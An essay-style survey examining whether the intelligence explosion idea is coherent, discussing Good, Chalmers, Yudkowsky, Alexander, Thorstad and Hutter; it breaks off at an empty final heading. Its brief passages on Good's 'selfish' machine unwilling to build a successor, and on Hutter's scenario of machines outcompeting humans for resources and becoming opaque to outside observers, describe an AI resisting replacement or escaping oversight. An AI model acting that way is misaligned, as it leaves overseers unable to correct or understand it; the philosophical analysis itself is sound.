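# Is the intelligence explosion a coherent idea, or a projection of the human mind onto machines?

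## What the intelligence explosion claim says, and what it would mean for it to be incoherent

An intelligence explosion is a supposed process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still, until machine intelligence has rapidly risen far beyond human intelligence. The British statistician Irving John Good named the idea in 1965. For decades afterwards people discussed it mainly on internet forums, in popular books and at private workshops, and the philosopher Chalmers (2010) regretted in *The Singularity* that academics had largely ignored it. The philosopher Ord (2026) reports in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that leading AI companies now increasingly talk of giving an AI system more and more of the work of designing its successor.

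Most disputes about an intelligence explosion concern whether and when it will happen. Some critics have the more basic doubt that there is anything definite to predict, because they suspect that people who talk of one are attributing features of the human mind to machines that may lack them. Whether that suspicion is fair depends on what the claim is and what critics mean by calling it incoherent.

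### Good's argument

Most of the paper in which the argument appeared, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is about something else: a theory of how networks of brain cells might carry meaning, which Good thought a designer of intelligent machines would need. The argument for the explosion takes only a few sentences. In steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
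2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

If "better machines" in step 3 means better than people can design, the step follows almost by logic alone, because a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines. Step 4 needs more argument, and Chalmers supplies part of it. A better designer than any human can design a machine more intelligent than the best that humans can design. Humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, so that machine can design one more intelligent than itself. The process must also repeat, which Ord finds implicit in Good's wording, with one AI system creating a second, the second creating a third, and so on.

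Good does not specify how large each gain would be or how much time would pass between one machine and the next. Suppose the first new machine scored ten points higher than its designer on some scale, and each later gain were half the previous one. The machines would keep improving forever but never gain more than a total of twenty points. An intelligence explosion therefore requires more than an endless series of improvements.

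The argument is also conditional: if someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, an explosion follows. Good separately forecast that such a machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but the conditional could still be true because it doesn't depend on when the machine is built. Good also made a separate remark that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That proviso concerns safety, and none of the four steps depends on it.

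Three years before, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had sketched the same development by another route. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He expected the development of science to become "explosive" at that point, which a note in the essay defines as far faster than any science had developed before. An observer could check whether science had sped up this much without scoring any machine's intelligence. Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it unlikely.

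### Four ideas that people run together

Writers on the subject often use "intelligence explosion", "recursive self-improvement", "speed explosion" and "singularity" as if they were interchangeable. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) puts three of them in order, with recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process it drives, and the singularity as the end state. This order is helpful, but each can occur without the next.

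Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each AI system helps to build a system that is better at building the next. The "self" is misleading, because the term covers programs that help to build an entirely new program as well as programs that rewrite their own files. Ord uses it for both, and also for cases where humans still do almost all the work and where the gains quickly fizzle out, so the loop can run without an explosion. Not every program that alters itself is part of such a loop. Zhang and his co-authors adopt a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who distinguishes three kinds of program: those that merely change their own code, as some computer viruses do, those that get better at a task by a fixed method, and those that get better at improving.

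A speed explosion is a runaway increase in computing speed or resources. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the argument for it in 1985, and Chalmers quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's short version from 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, the fourth takes three months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four years, so there would be infinitely many doublings within four years.

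Nothing in this calculation makes the designers any cleverer. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He called a mind that is merely fast "weak superhumanity" and kept "strong superhumanity" for something more than a faster clock, though he found it hard to say precisely what. Chalmers regards the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, and the computer scientist Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, builds much of his analysis on the difference. The distinction also matters for several recent economic models of recursive self-improvement, which track how much work an AI system does with a given amount of computation. Ord observes that such models show growth in efficiency, or labour, and not in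 intelligence.

"Singularity" is the most ambiguous of the four terms. Loosely, it means technological change so rapid that nobody can foresee what comes after. Vinge traces this use to a remark by John von Neumann, reported by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, about a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge thinks von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind. In mathematics, singular growth is growth that would pass every finite level before some finite date. The four-year series above is an example. A quantity that doubles every year is not, because it eventually passes every level but there is no date by which it has passed them all. Ord gives the standard formula, in which a capability *A* grows at the rate d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ. Growth is exponential when *r* is 1 and singular when *r* is greater than 1. He adds intermediate cases, such as growth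 at the rate *A* log *A*, which eventually outpaces every exponential but is not singular.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will reach infinity. A singular curve may fit the facts for a while and then stop fitting, as exponential curves do when a population runs short of food. Chalmers likewise expects the laws of physics to set limits, but thinks machines might far exceed human capacity before reaching them. So a critic who proves that intelligence cannot become infinite has refuted singular growth, but not the intelligence explosion.

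### Three ways to be incoherent, and one way to be wrong

"Incoherent" is a broad word of abuse, and it covers at least three complaints that call for different replies.

One way the claim could be incoherent is that its words have no clear meaning when applied to machines. "This sonata is taller than that one" is grammatical, but nobody has settled what would make one sonata taller than another. Similarly, a critic may say that teachers and psychologists have worked out ways to compare children's intelligence, but nothing comparable settles what it means for one program to be ten times as intelligent as another. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) mostly accepts the word "intelligence", but he too asks what it means to claim that artificial agents have become thirty-three million times as intelligent as they were fifty years ago. A reply would have to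 define the term and give some reason to think the definition captures what people meant.

A different complaint is that the claim contradicts itself. The sentence "She wrote down the largest whole number" uses only ordinary words, but it cannot be true because you can add one to any whole number. To show that the explosion is incoherent in this way, a critic would have to derive a contradiction from the idea of a system that designs a better system than itself. The critic might argue that a designer must completely understand what it designs, and that no system can completely understand anything more capable than itself. A defender could answer by finding a fault in the derivation, or by describing one consistent case, however unlikely, in which a system produces a better one.

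The remaining complaint is that the claim presupposes something that does not exist. Eighteenth-century chemists held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and they could have argued about whether charcoal contains more of it than iron does. They would have understood one another, and neither answer contradicts itself, but phlogiston does not exist. A critic of the intelligence explosion may likewise say that a machine's general intelligence is not a real quantity, so it cannot rise, or that the machine has no self to do the improving.

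Unlike the other two complaints, this one can be supported or undermined by observation. People discovered that there was no phlogiston by weighing things, and tests on machines could likewise provide evidence for or against a general ability. A defender of the explosion could also try to repair the claim by restating it in terms of some other quantity, as later chemists restated the facts about burning in terms of oxygen. Chalmers concedes that talk of greater-than-human AI makes no sense unless intelligence exists and different systems can have more or less of it. He first assumes this, then promises a version of the argument that doesn't need the assumption.

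All of this is separate from the complaint that the claim is false or improbable. "A hundred million people will live in London by 2030" is coherent, but no one should believe it. Thorstad's main objection is to the claim's plausibility. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a sound concept and that machines might approach the human level, but he disputes the rate of growth. In one model he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad finds the evidence for anything like this far too weak.

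Luuk (2026) also argues about pace in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. He reasons that a more intelligent investigator picks better hypotheses but still has to wait for the result of each test. In his simulations, an investigator that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, as they might be in software, and in 902 units when each test took a hundred times as long, as in a laboratory. The two settings also differed in other respects, and such a simulation illustrates an assumption more than it confirms one. Luuk and Thorstad each have to understand the claim to find it doubtful, so neither can be calling it meaningless.

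### Projection from the human mind

Anthropomorphic projection means ascribing a feature of human minds to a machine without evidence that the machine has it. In 1962, Good considered a related objection, that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and that perhaps machines could feel after all. The "as if" is important because an engineer can predict a missile's path quite well by thinking of it as chasing an aircraft, without assuming that it feels anything. The engineer would be projecting if they concluded that the missile will be disappointed when it misses.

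Projecting a human feature onto machines is a fault in someone's evidence, but their conclusion may still be true. A machine could turn out to have the feature, perhaps because its builders copied it from people. In his 1965 paper, Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought that man would probably construct it "in his own image". So the charge of projection does not by itself show that the explosion is incoherent, and the critic must also show that the explosion depends on the feature.

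Critics name two such features, and one is a single scale of intelligence. People readily rank one another as more or less clever overall, and Good's series of lizard, baby and Newton extends the ranking to animals and machines. His later definition of an ultraintelligent machine depends less on such a scale, because one could check separately whether the machine is better than any person at each activity, such as playing chess, proving theorems or designing circuits. Thorstad still thinks it most natural to read Good as assuming one unambiguous concept of general intelligence.

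The other feature is a unified self with goals. A person has one body and one set of memories, and acts on their own wishes, usually including the wish to stay alive. Good imagined something similar in the machine when he worried that a selfish one might not want to replace itself with a better design. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

### One thing, one agent, one lineage

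The claim that the improving machine is "one" can have three meanings, and much of the argument about selves depends on which meaning a writer has in mind.

To be *one thing* is to be a single entity. A person is one thing, even when she wants both to smoke and to quit. To be *one agent* is to act from a single set of goals. A company of thousands of people can do this, for example when it closes a factory to pursue the firm's aims, which many of its employees may not share. To be *one lineage* is to form a chain in which each member helps to produce the next. A line of car models is one lineage because engineers begin each new model from the drawings, tools and test results of the old one, even though the cars are separate objects and have no goals.

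Good's selfish machine would have been both one thing and one agent. Ord describes AI systems repeatedly designing other AI systems, which form a lineage and may or may not form anything more. Good did not think it mattered much how the machines were counted. He expected them to communicate so as to act as a single machine, and remarked that, given close enough links, whether to count one machine or several would be "a matter of definition".

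### Who holds which position

Good, Chalmers and Hutter all take the intelligence explosion to be a meaningful possibility, although Hutter thinks its meaning is less obvious than it looks. Ord thinks the feedback loop can be studied mathematically, but acknowledges that we still lack a model of growth in intelligence itself. Vinge thought that large computer networks, together with their users, might become superhumanly intelligent, so his view does not require a single machine.

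Thorstad lists Nunn, Heylighen and Prinz as critics who question the concept of general intelligence or its use in this case. John Searle and Ned Block hold that a system could reproduce the behaviour of a human brain and still have no mind, an objection Chalmers sets aside by counting only behaviour as intelligence. J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argue, for different reasons, that no computer can do everything a human mind does. Their objection is to the claim that a first ultraintelligent machine will arrive. Thorstad and Luuk accept that the intelligence explosion claim makes sense, but doubt that machines would improve nearly as fast as it requires.

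## The case that the idea is coherent

Chalmers sets out his argument in numbered premises so that anyone who rejects the intelligence explosion has to say which premise is false. He states it first in terms of intelligence, then without using the word. Other defenders define intelligence in a way that fits machines, or argue that an imprecise concept is good enough.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

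Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

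"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, and these time limits matter. The economist Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade. In his 2012 reply to twenty-six commentaries, Chalmers answered that this rate would add only 90 points in 300 years, which might get people to the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++.

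Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation to argue that there will be AI. He reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will one day be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that a system that behaves like a person counts as AI. He had also argued that engineers should be able to match what evolution achieved without foresight. But Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that evolution may produce intelligence only by extraordinary luck, and that we would find ourselves on a planet where it had happened, however rare such planets were. Chalmers then gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

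Whether human-level AI leads to smarter-than-human AI (AI+) depends on how people make it. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but there is no obvious way to improve it to get more intelligent children. Copying brains more accurately would not by itself produce anything more intelligent than the original brains. Machine learning looks more promising, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

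The step from AI+ to AI++ makes Good's argument explicit. AI₁ is the earliest AI+, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the gap in intelligence between them. AI₁ creates AI₂, which is more intelligent than AI₁ by at least δ, AI₂ creates AI₃ with at least the same gain, and so on. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains may approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definition excludes such a series, since every gain must be at least δ. He is right about the definition, but he still needs a reason to think that each system can produce a gain of that size.

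His reason is the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can design something at least 10% more intelligent than anything people can design, so it can outdo itself by 10%, and its successor can do the same. At this rate machines would be a hundred times as intelligent as people after 49 generations. If each gain were instead half the previous one, they would never get more than about 21% beyond people. (Both sums assume a scale on which percentages of intelligence mean something, and Chalmers concedes that the argument can fail if one changes the scale.)

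Chalmers doesn't need the thesis to hold for every possible system, or forever. It only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, and for long enough to reach AI++. His evidence is that small differences in design ability among people seem to make large differences to what they design. Turing designed a computer, for example, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This is weak support, because Turing also had a mathematical education and able colleagues, and comparing two people doesn't show whether gains would continue from one machine to the next.

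All three premises include the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war that destroys the computer industry, a shortage of energy, a ban on AI+, or a machine that, like Good's selfish one, does not want a successor. Chalmers thinks unwillingness is the most likely obstacle. He does not count everything that could prevent an explosion as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion nearly trivial.

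Chalmers admits that the line between lacking an ability and being stopped from using it by a defeater is still blurry. A machine that knows how to design its successor but can't get enough computing power to train it could be described either way. Chalmers says that how we classify such cases doesn't matter for his purposes, but it does matter for testing the argument, because a defender could blame every failure on a defeater and never have to give the argument up.

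### Leaving out the word "intelligence"

Chalmers restates the argument in terms of two capacities for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single property. The first, *G*, is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more G are at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. The second, *H*, is something we care about, such as the ability to do science, and it rises if G rises far enough. If we can create systems with more G than our own, then G and H will both explode unless something prevents it.

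In his formal version, G(*x*) is a system's score for the capacity, and G′(*x*) is the highest score of any system that *x* can create. G is self-amplifying, relative to us, if two conditions hold. First, we can create a system that scores higher than we do, so G′(us) > G(us). Second, whenever one system descended from us has a higher G than another, the ratio of their G′ scores is at least as great as the ratio of their G scores.

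Suppose we score 100 and can create a system that scores 110. That system scores 1.1 times as much as we do, so the best system it can create scores at least 121, which is 1.1 times the score of the best we can create. The next scores at least 133.1, and so on. The link between G and H can be much looser. For any level of H, however high, there only has to be some level of G that guarantees it.

Chalmers suggests programming ability as an example of G and some specific reasoning ability as an example of H. He doesn't claim that everything we value would rise with G, and thinks scientific ability is more likely to do so than happiness. But a designer may be able to create systems with a capacity it lacks. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not have beaten him themselves. Similarly, a highly intelligent but unhappy machine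 might create happy ones.

This version doesn't mention general intelligence, so it answers those who doubt that general intelligence exists. It also makes clear that they can still dispute whether any capacity is self-amplifying and whether the capacities we care about rise with it.

### Intelligence as hitting small targets

In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define intelligence by results. They take a system's optimization power, which is its ability to bring about the outcomes it prefers across many kinds of situation, and divide it by the resources the system uses. They include resources because, if two systems achieve the same results, the one that needs less time and computing power seems more intelligent.

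The definition comes from Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he asks readers to imagine jumbling the parts of a car at random. Hardly any of the arrangements would move, and still fewer would travel as well as the original. A designer who finds one of the good arrangements has hit a very small target in a very large space of possible arrangements.

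Yudkowsky (2013) explains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* why the definition should also include range and efficiency. Deep Blue could steer a chess game towards a win but could do nothing else. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but an engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Natural selection also works across many domains, but far more slowly than an engineer.

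Natural selection is the best evidence that the definition leaves out the human mind. It counts as an optimizer because it has produced eyes and wings, but nobody supposes that it thinks. Muehlhauser and Salamon adopt the definition partly because they hope it will avoid objections to human-centred notions of intelligence. The word "prefers" requires only a ranking of outcomes, such as a win above a draw in chess, so it need not refer to a mental state. An observer must choose the ranking before seeing the results. Otherwise a boulder that rolls down a hill would count as a superb optimizer, because the observer could rank the place where it stops above all others.

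Someone must also decide how much each kind of situation counts. The Legg-Hutter measure gives more weight to simpler environments. The phrase "optimization power" has a second use that can mislead. According to *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), Nick Bostrom uses it to mean the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, which a company's engineers could supply.

### Yudkowsky's question about returns

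Yudkowsky prefers not to rest the case on his own definition of intelligence. He imagines early scientists asking why fire is hot, and someone demanding that they define "fire". If they answer "the release of phlogiston", they have committed themselves to a theory. They would do better to point at the bright orange stuff coming off the sticks. Likewise, he uses "intelligence" to mean whatever comes out of brains and lets people play chess, price bonds and work out gravity.

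Yudkowsky also warns against definitions that settle the matter too easily. Matt Mahoney defined self-improvement as an increase in the complexity of a program cut off from the outside world, and one can prove that such an increase must be extremely slow. He replies that a program might rewrite its own code for a week and then solve a hard problem in biology without meeting Mahoney's definition, so the proof would be sound but should not reassure anyone.

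He instead asks how much a system gains from using cognitive work to improve its hardware or algorithms. He illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The reaction would have levelled off if that average had been below 1.

Yudkowsky describes a range of possibilities for AI. If work spent on improvement returns less than was put in, progress fizzles out. In his example, returns grow only as the logarithm of the work, so a million units of work return about 14 units, and reinvesting those 14 raises the next return by about 0.00001. If the return is slightly more than the work put in, the result resembles ordinary economic growth. An explosion requires returns that are both quick and much larger than the work put in.

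The speed of growth depends on generation time, the time one turn of the loop takes. In the Chicago pile, a small fraction of the neutrons emerged after a delay, and the reaction could not grow without them. If the neutrons released at once had been enough to give the same growth factor of 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

This question doesn't refer to human beings. Yudkowsky writes "agency" rather than "agent" to include well-coordinated groups, and he counts an AI as reinvesting if it writes an entirely new AI, builds a better chip factory or earns money to rent more servers. But nobody can count units of cognitive work the way physicists count neutrons. Yudkowsky treats finding good definitions as part of the problem, and suggests that people reason about kinds of growth closer to what they can observe. The question makes sense without a unit,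 just as people could ask whether one day was hotter than another before they had thermometers, even though they couldn't have said how many times hotter it was.

### Strength, steroids and Platonism

Another charge is that believers in an intelligence explosion must be Platonists, who think of intelligence as a perfect essence that things have more or less of. The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander (2023), in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, replies that intelligence need only exist in the fuzzy way that strength does. Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother is a convenient way of saying that he would beat her at boxing, wrestling, lifting weights and much else. The question of whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, if one of them boxes better and the other lifts more, but Tyson is still stronger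 than the grandmother.

A word like "intelligence" is useful only if the abilities it covers go together. Alexander reports that people's scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72, which is close to the correlation of 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. He says it would be fair to abandon the word "strength" if arm strength turned out to have nothing to do with grip strength.

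Alexander then describes a strength explosion. A box of steroids has a lid so tight that only a very strong person can open it, and anyone who does can take the steroids and become even stronger. He claims only that this deliberately dull example shows an explosion is coherent, not that one is likely. It answers the complaint that the idea contradicts itself, because it describes a consistent case in which having more of something lets you get more of it.

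But one box gives only one gain, and an explosion would need a long row of boxes, with each dose making the person strong enough to open the next lid. Whether machines face such a row is again the question about returns. The fuzziness of the concept causes more trouble in the middle of the process than at the end. A machine as far above us as Einstein is above a toddler would plainly be more intelligent than we are. Successive models in a lineage may be more like Tyson and Schwarzenegger, with the new one better at some things and worse at others. In that case, there may be no fact about whether intelligence has gone up.

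*contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq*, a reply to Alexander, disputes that the comparison with strength applies to machines. It argues that people's abilities correlate largely because people have much the same architecture, and that there is no good answer to whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car. One reader accepted much of this but thought the argument for an explosion still works, only slightly weakened, if intelligence is a bundle of capacities. Chalmers's G and H show how the argument could work in that case.

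### Good's argument in measurable terms

Good's argument uses the words "intellectual", "clever" and "intelligence". Replacing each with something an observer could measure is one way to see how much the argument depends on them. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, partly does this. He thinks a commonsense notion of intelligence is enough, but he describes the explosion by its output, as discovery at 100 or 1,000 times the human rate. At 1,000 times, a machine could get from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day.

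The fuller rewriting below is this report's own, and it uses an imaginary test. Every contestant, human or machine, gets ninety days and the same computers, so nobody can win by running on a faster chip. A contestant's *work score* is the number of jobs it finishes per day from a standard list, which includes repairing programs and laying out circuits. Its *building score* is the highest work score of any program it writes in the ninety days.

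| Good's argument | In measurable terms | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity | Machine M₁ far outscores every human team on each job and on building | Yes, as a definition, though it covers only what the test covers |
| Designing machines is one of these activities | The test includes building | Yes, because whoever wrote the test put it there |
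| So the machine could design better machines | M₁ writes a program, M₂, with a higher work score than any program a human team writes | Yes, by logic |
| The new machine is better than its designer (unstated) | M₂ has a higher work score than M₁ | Only if people built M₁ under the same conditions; otherwise it needs evidence |
| The process repeats (implied) | M₂ has a higher building score than M₁, M₃ than M₂, and so on | Needs evidence |
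| There is an explosion | The gains do not dwindle away, and the machines do not need longer and longer to make them | Needs evidence |
| Human intelligence is left far behind | The machines also far outscore people at work that is not in the test | Needs evidence |

In the rewritten version, what a machine "could" design depends on how much time and computing power it has. Suppose people took ten years and a vast amount of computing power to build M₁. M₁ might beat every human team over ninety days and still be unable to write anything as good as itself in that time.

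The argument has a similar gap where the process repeats. M₂ might have a higher work score than M₁ only because it lays out circuits faster, and be no better at building programs. The lineage would then stop improving after one step, even though the parts of the argument that hold by logic or definition would still be true.

Parodies of Good's argument fail at the same steps. Chalmers reports one from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley, in which a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities. These include teaching teachers, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, leading to a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone expects such an explosion. As Chalmers says, a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the human brain may limit what any pupil can learn.

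In his parody *Is The City-ularity Near?*, Robin Hanson imagines people racing to discover a theory of how to build super-cities. He finds this implausible because good cities come mostly from getting many details right, with no sudden leap that puts one city far ahead. He is sceptical of a sudden leap in AI design for similar reasons. Both parodies are easy to understand. We reject them because of what we know about teachers and cities, and we would likewise have to judge Good's argument by what we know about machines.

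### Is G only a placeholder?

Chalmers defines G as a capacity that amplifies itself and then concludes that it will grow. One might suspect that this is circular, like the explanation a doctor gives in a play by Molière, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep.

A trivial G is easy to find. Suppose a program scores 2 if it is version 1 of some product, 4 if it is version 2, 8 if it is version 3, and so on, and that each version can help produce the next. These scores satisfy both of Chalmers's formal conditions, since each version can produce one with twice its own score. They will explode even if every version is worse than the last. Chalmers can reply that G must measure a cognitive capacity, which a version number does not. But a defender then has to name the capacity and say how to measure it before checking whether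 it grows.

Chalmers's own candidate, programming ability, passes that test. People can measure it without knowing whether it amplifies itself, so it is more than a placeholder. Whether it does amplify itself is less clear, because building a better AI may take data, chips and experiments as well as good code. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, quoted in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), accuses Chalmers of confusing the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. In Chalmers's notation, Walsh's point is that a high G does not guarantee a high G′. Chalmers hasn't confused the two, because he states the link between them as a premise, but he hasn't shown that programming ability satisfies that premise.

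*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that no AI architecture has shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement, since people still define the goals and the space of possible changes even when models train in loops. The claim covers systems that existed by December 2025, and later ones could refute it. The paper also calls the intelligence explosion "an elegant theoretical possibility", so it disputes the evidence for the idea rather than its meaning.

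Several commentators whom Chalmers answered in 2012 thought he was measuring the wrong thing. Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers answered that such a measure would still capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would be important, and that the argument might also work for a less human-centred measure. This seems right. A test of how well machines cure human diseases is human-centred, but machines can still do better or worse at it. But Chalmers cannot assume that a score which predicts many other abilities in people will also predict them in machines, and he had already called this assumption far from trivial in his 2010 paper.

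Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen and Chris Nunn each feared that AI would lack something essential to intelligence. For Greenfield it was understanding, for Heylighen a body, and for Nunn a culture. Chalmers replied that his argument doesn't equate intelligence with information processing. He said it could be restated in terms of understanding, so that systems with greater understanding will create systems with greater understanding still, and that engineers can give an AI a body and a society if it needs them. The substitution is legitimate, but the claim about understanding needs its own evidence, because someone could understand a great deal about poetry or grief and be no better at designing a machine that understands them.

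Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer could never reach AI++ because it could never create a machine able to compute things that no ordinary computer can. Chalmers pointed out that if human brains belong to the same computational class as ordinary computers, then so do the brains of mice, apes and Einstein, so there is plenty of room for differences in intelligence within that class. Igor Aleksander thought that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds before they could design a more intelligent one. Chalmers replied that they might copy a brain without understanding it, or use machine learning or artificial evolution to reach intelligence by a different route.

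None of the twenty-six commentaries examined the proportionality thesis. Chalmers called this a mild disappointment, since he suspected that his argument's success depended largely on the thesis.

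## Hutter's analysis: what would explode, and who would notice

Chalmers argues for an intelligence explosion without defining intelligence. Hutter agrees with nearly all of his conclusions but thinks the missing definition hides a puzzle. If machines improve so fast that the people watching can no longer make sense of them, but the machines notice nothing unusual, it is unclear whether an intelligence explosion has happened.

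Hutter approaches the puzzle by imagining a simulated world, like the online world Second Life, inhabited by software agents intelligent enough to build a more intelligent next generation. He suggests picturing the first inhabitants as uploaded humans, meaning simulations of people's scanned brains. He calls the inhabitants insiders. Outsiders are ordinary people who watch from the physical world and whose thinking does not speed up.

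### What outsiders would see

The society can gain computing power in two ways. In an outward explosion, it turns more and more matter into computers of fixed efficiency. Outsiders would have to compete with it for resources, and Hutter expects them to lose. In an inward explosion, the amount of matter stays the same and the computers become more efficient until they reach the limits of physics. Outsiders could watch this from a safe distance.

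At first, outsiders might follow what the insiders are doing. Then events would move too fast, and the outsiders would have to record them and replay them in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Eventually their recording equipment would not keep up either, and they could measure only coarse statistical or physical properties of the computers. The insiders could slow down to explain themselves, but a human brain can take in only a limited amount. Someone who kept adding artificial parts to their brain could follow for longer, but those parts would soon do nearly all the thinking, making that person in effect an insider.

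Hutter supports this picture with an argument about data compression:

1. To compress a message is to remove its regularities. A string of a trillion zeros, for example, shrinks to a short instruction to print zero a trillion times.
2. A message that nobody could compress any further has no regularities left, so an observer can't tell it from random noise.
3. The insiders have good reasons to compress their information, such as saving memory.
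4. So as they become more intelligent, their activity may look more and more like noise from outside.

Step 2 is a well-known result, and it applies to anyone who only intercepts the messages. But outsiders could also judge the insiders by what they produce. In Hutter's account, the insiders supply blueprints for better computers, and outsiders could measure how fast those computers run. They could also ask for the prime factors of an enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check by multiplying. So outsiders could have good evidence that the insiders were becoming more capable, even if the insiders' messages were gibberish to them. Outsiders would stop getting this evidence if the insiders stopped answering, and Hutter expects intelligent exchanges to end after a brief period.

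Robin Hanson doubts there would be such a definite end. In *Hutter on Singularity*, he points out that farming societies changed too fast for foragers to follow easily, and industrial cities changed too fast for farmers, but there was never a sharp boundary beyond which understanding became impossible. These precedents are only a partial guide, because foragers, farmers and factory workers all have the same kind of brain.

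### What insiders would notice

The insiders' experience depends on how much computing power they have and what they use it for. If their computing power is fixed, Hutter expects new inventions and fashions, and perhaps sudden collapses of the society. He thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible in this case, even if the insiders improve their algorithms.

Later evidence makes that less certain. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, estimates that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about three each year over the past decade. This has much the same effect as tripling the number of computers every year. But the researchers who found these algorithms also had more computers to experiment on each year, so the figure doesn't measure what they could have achieved with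 a fixed number.

Suppose instead that computing power grows and the insiders use it to run their whole world faster. If everything doubles in speed, an insider thinks twice as fast, but her kettle also boils twice as fast. She has as many thoughts as before while she waits for it, so she can't detect the change. If she has a window onto the physical world, she will see it slow down. If the growth in speed is singular, meaning that speed increases without limit as some finite physical date approaches, she could live through an endless future before that date, and the physical world would seem to her to come to a halt.

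The insiders could also use the extra computing power to add inhabitants, giving each the same amount as before. Hutter argues that this fixed amount would keep individual intelligence bounded, however good the algorithms became. The society might still produce more inventions per year, and if we regard it as a single organism, its intelligence might explode. Ant colonies, for example, seem more intelligent than single ants. But he doubts that adding individuals raises intelligence without limit, because he sees no clear tendency for decisions to become more intelligent when more individuals take part.

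The last possibility is to change an agent's speed relative to its surroundings. If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information for each decision, as when slow colleagues start answering promptly. If only the agent speeds up, it has longer to think about each piece of information. Either change can lead to better decisions, so extra speed sometimes increases intelligence. Hutter suspects that both have limits, because an agent can use only so much information and can learn only so much by thinking longer about a small amount of it.

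Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might happen unobserved, like a tree falling in a forest with nobody there to hear it. The comparison best fits a uniform speed-up, but in that case it is doubtful that anyone would have become more intelligent. A real gain in intelligence would leave evidence inside the simulation. An insider could keep an old chess program and count how often a new one beats it, and the count would not depend on the simulation's speed. Members of a growing society could read statistics about its inventions, even if none of them had become cleverer.

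Hutter allows that outsiders might see intelligence rise to a certain level. If that level were far above the human level, they would have seen an intelligence explosion, though not all of it.

### A score for any agent

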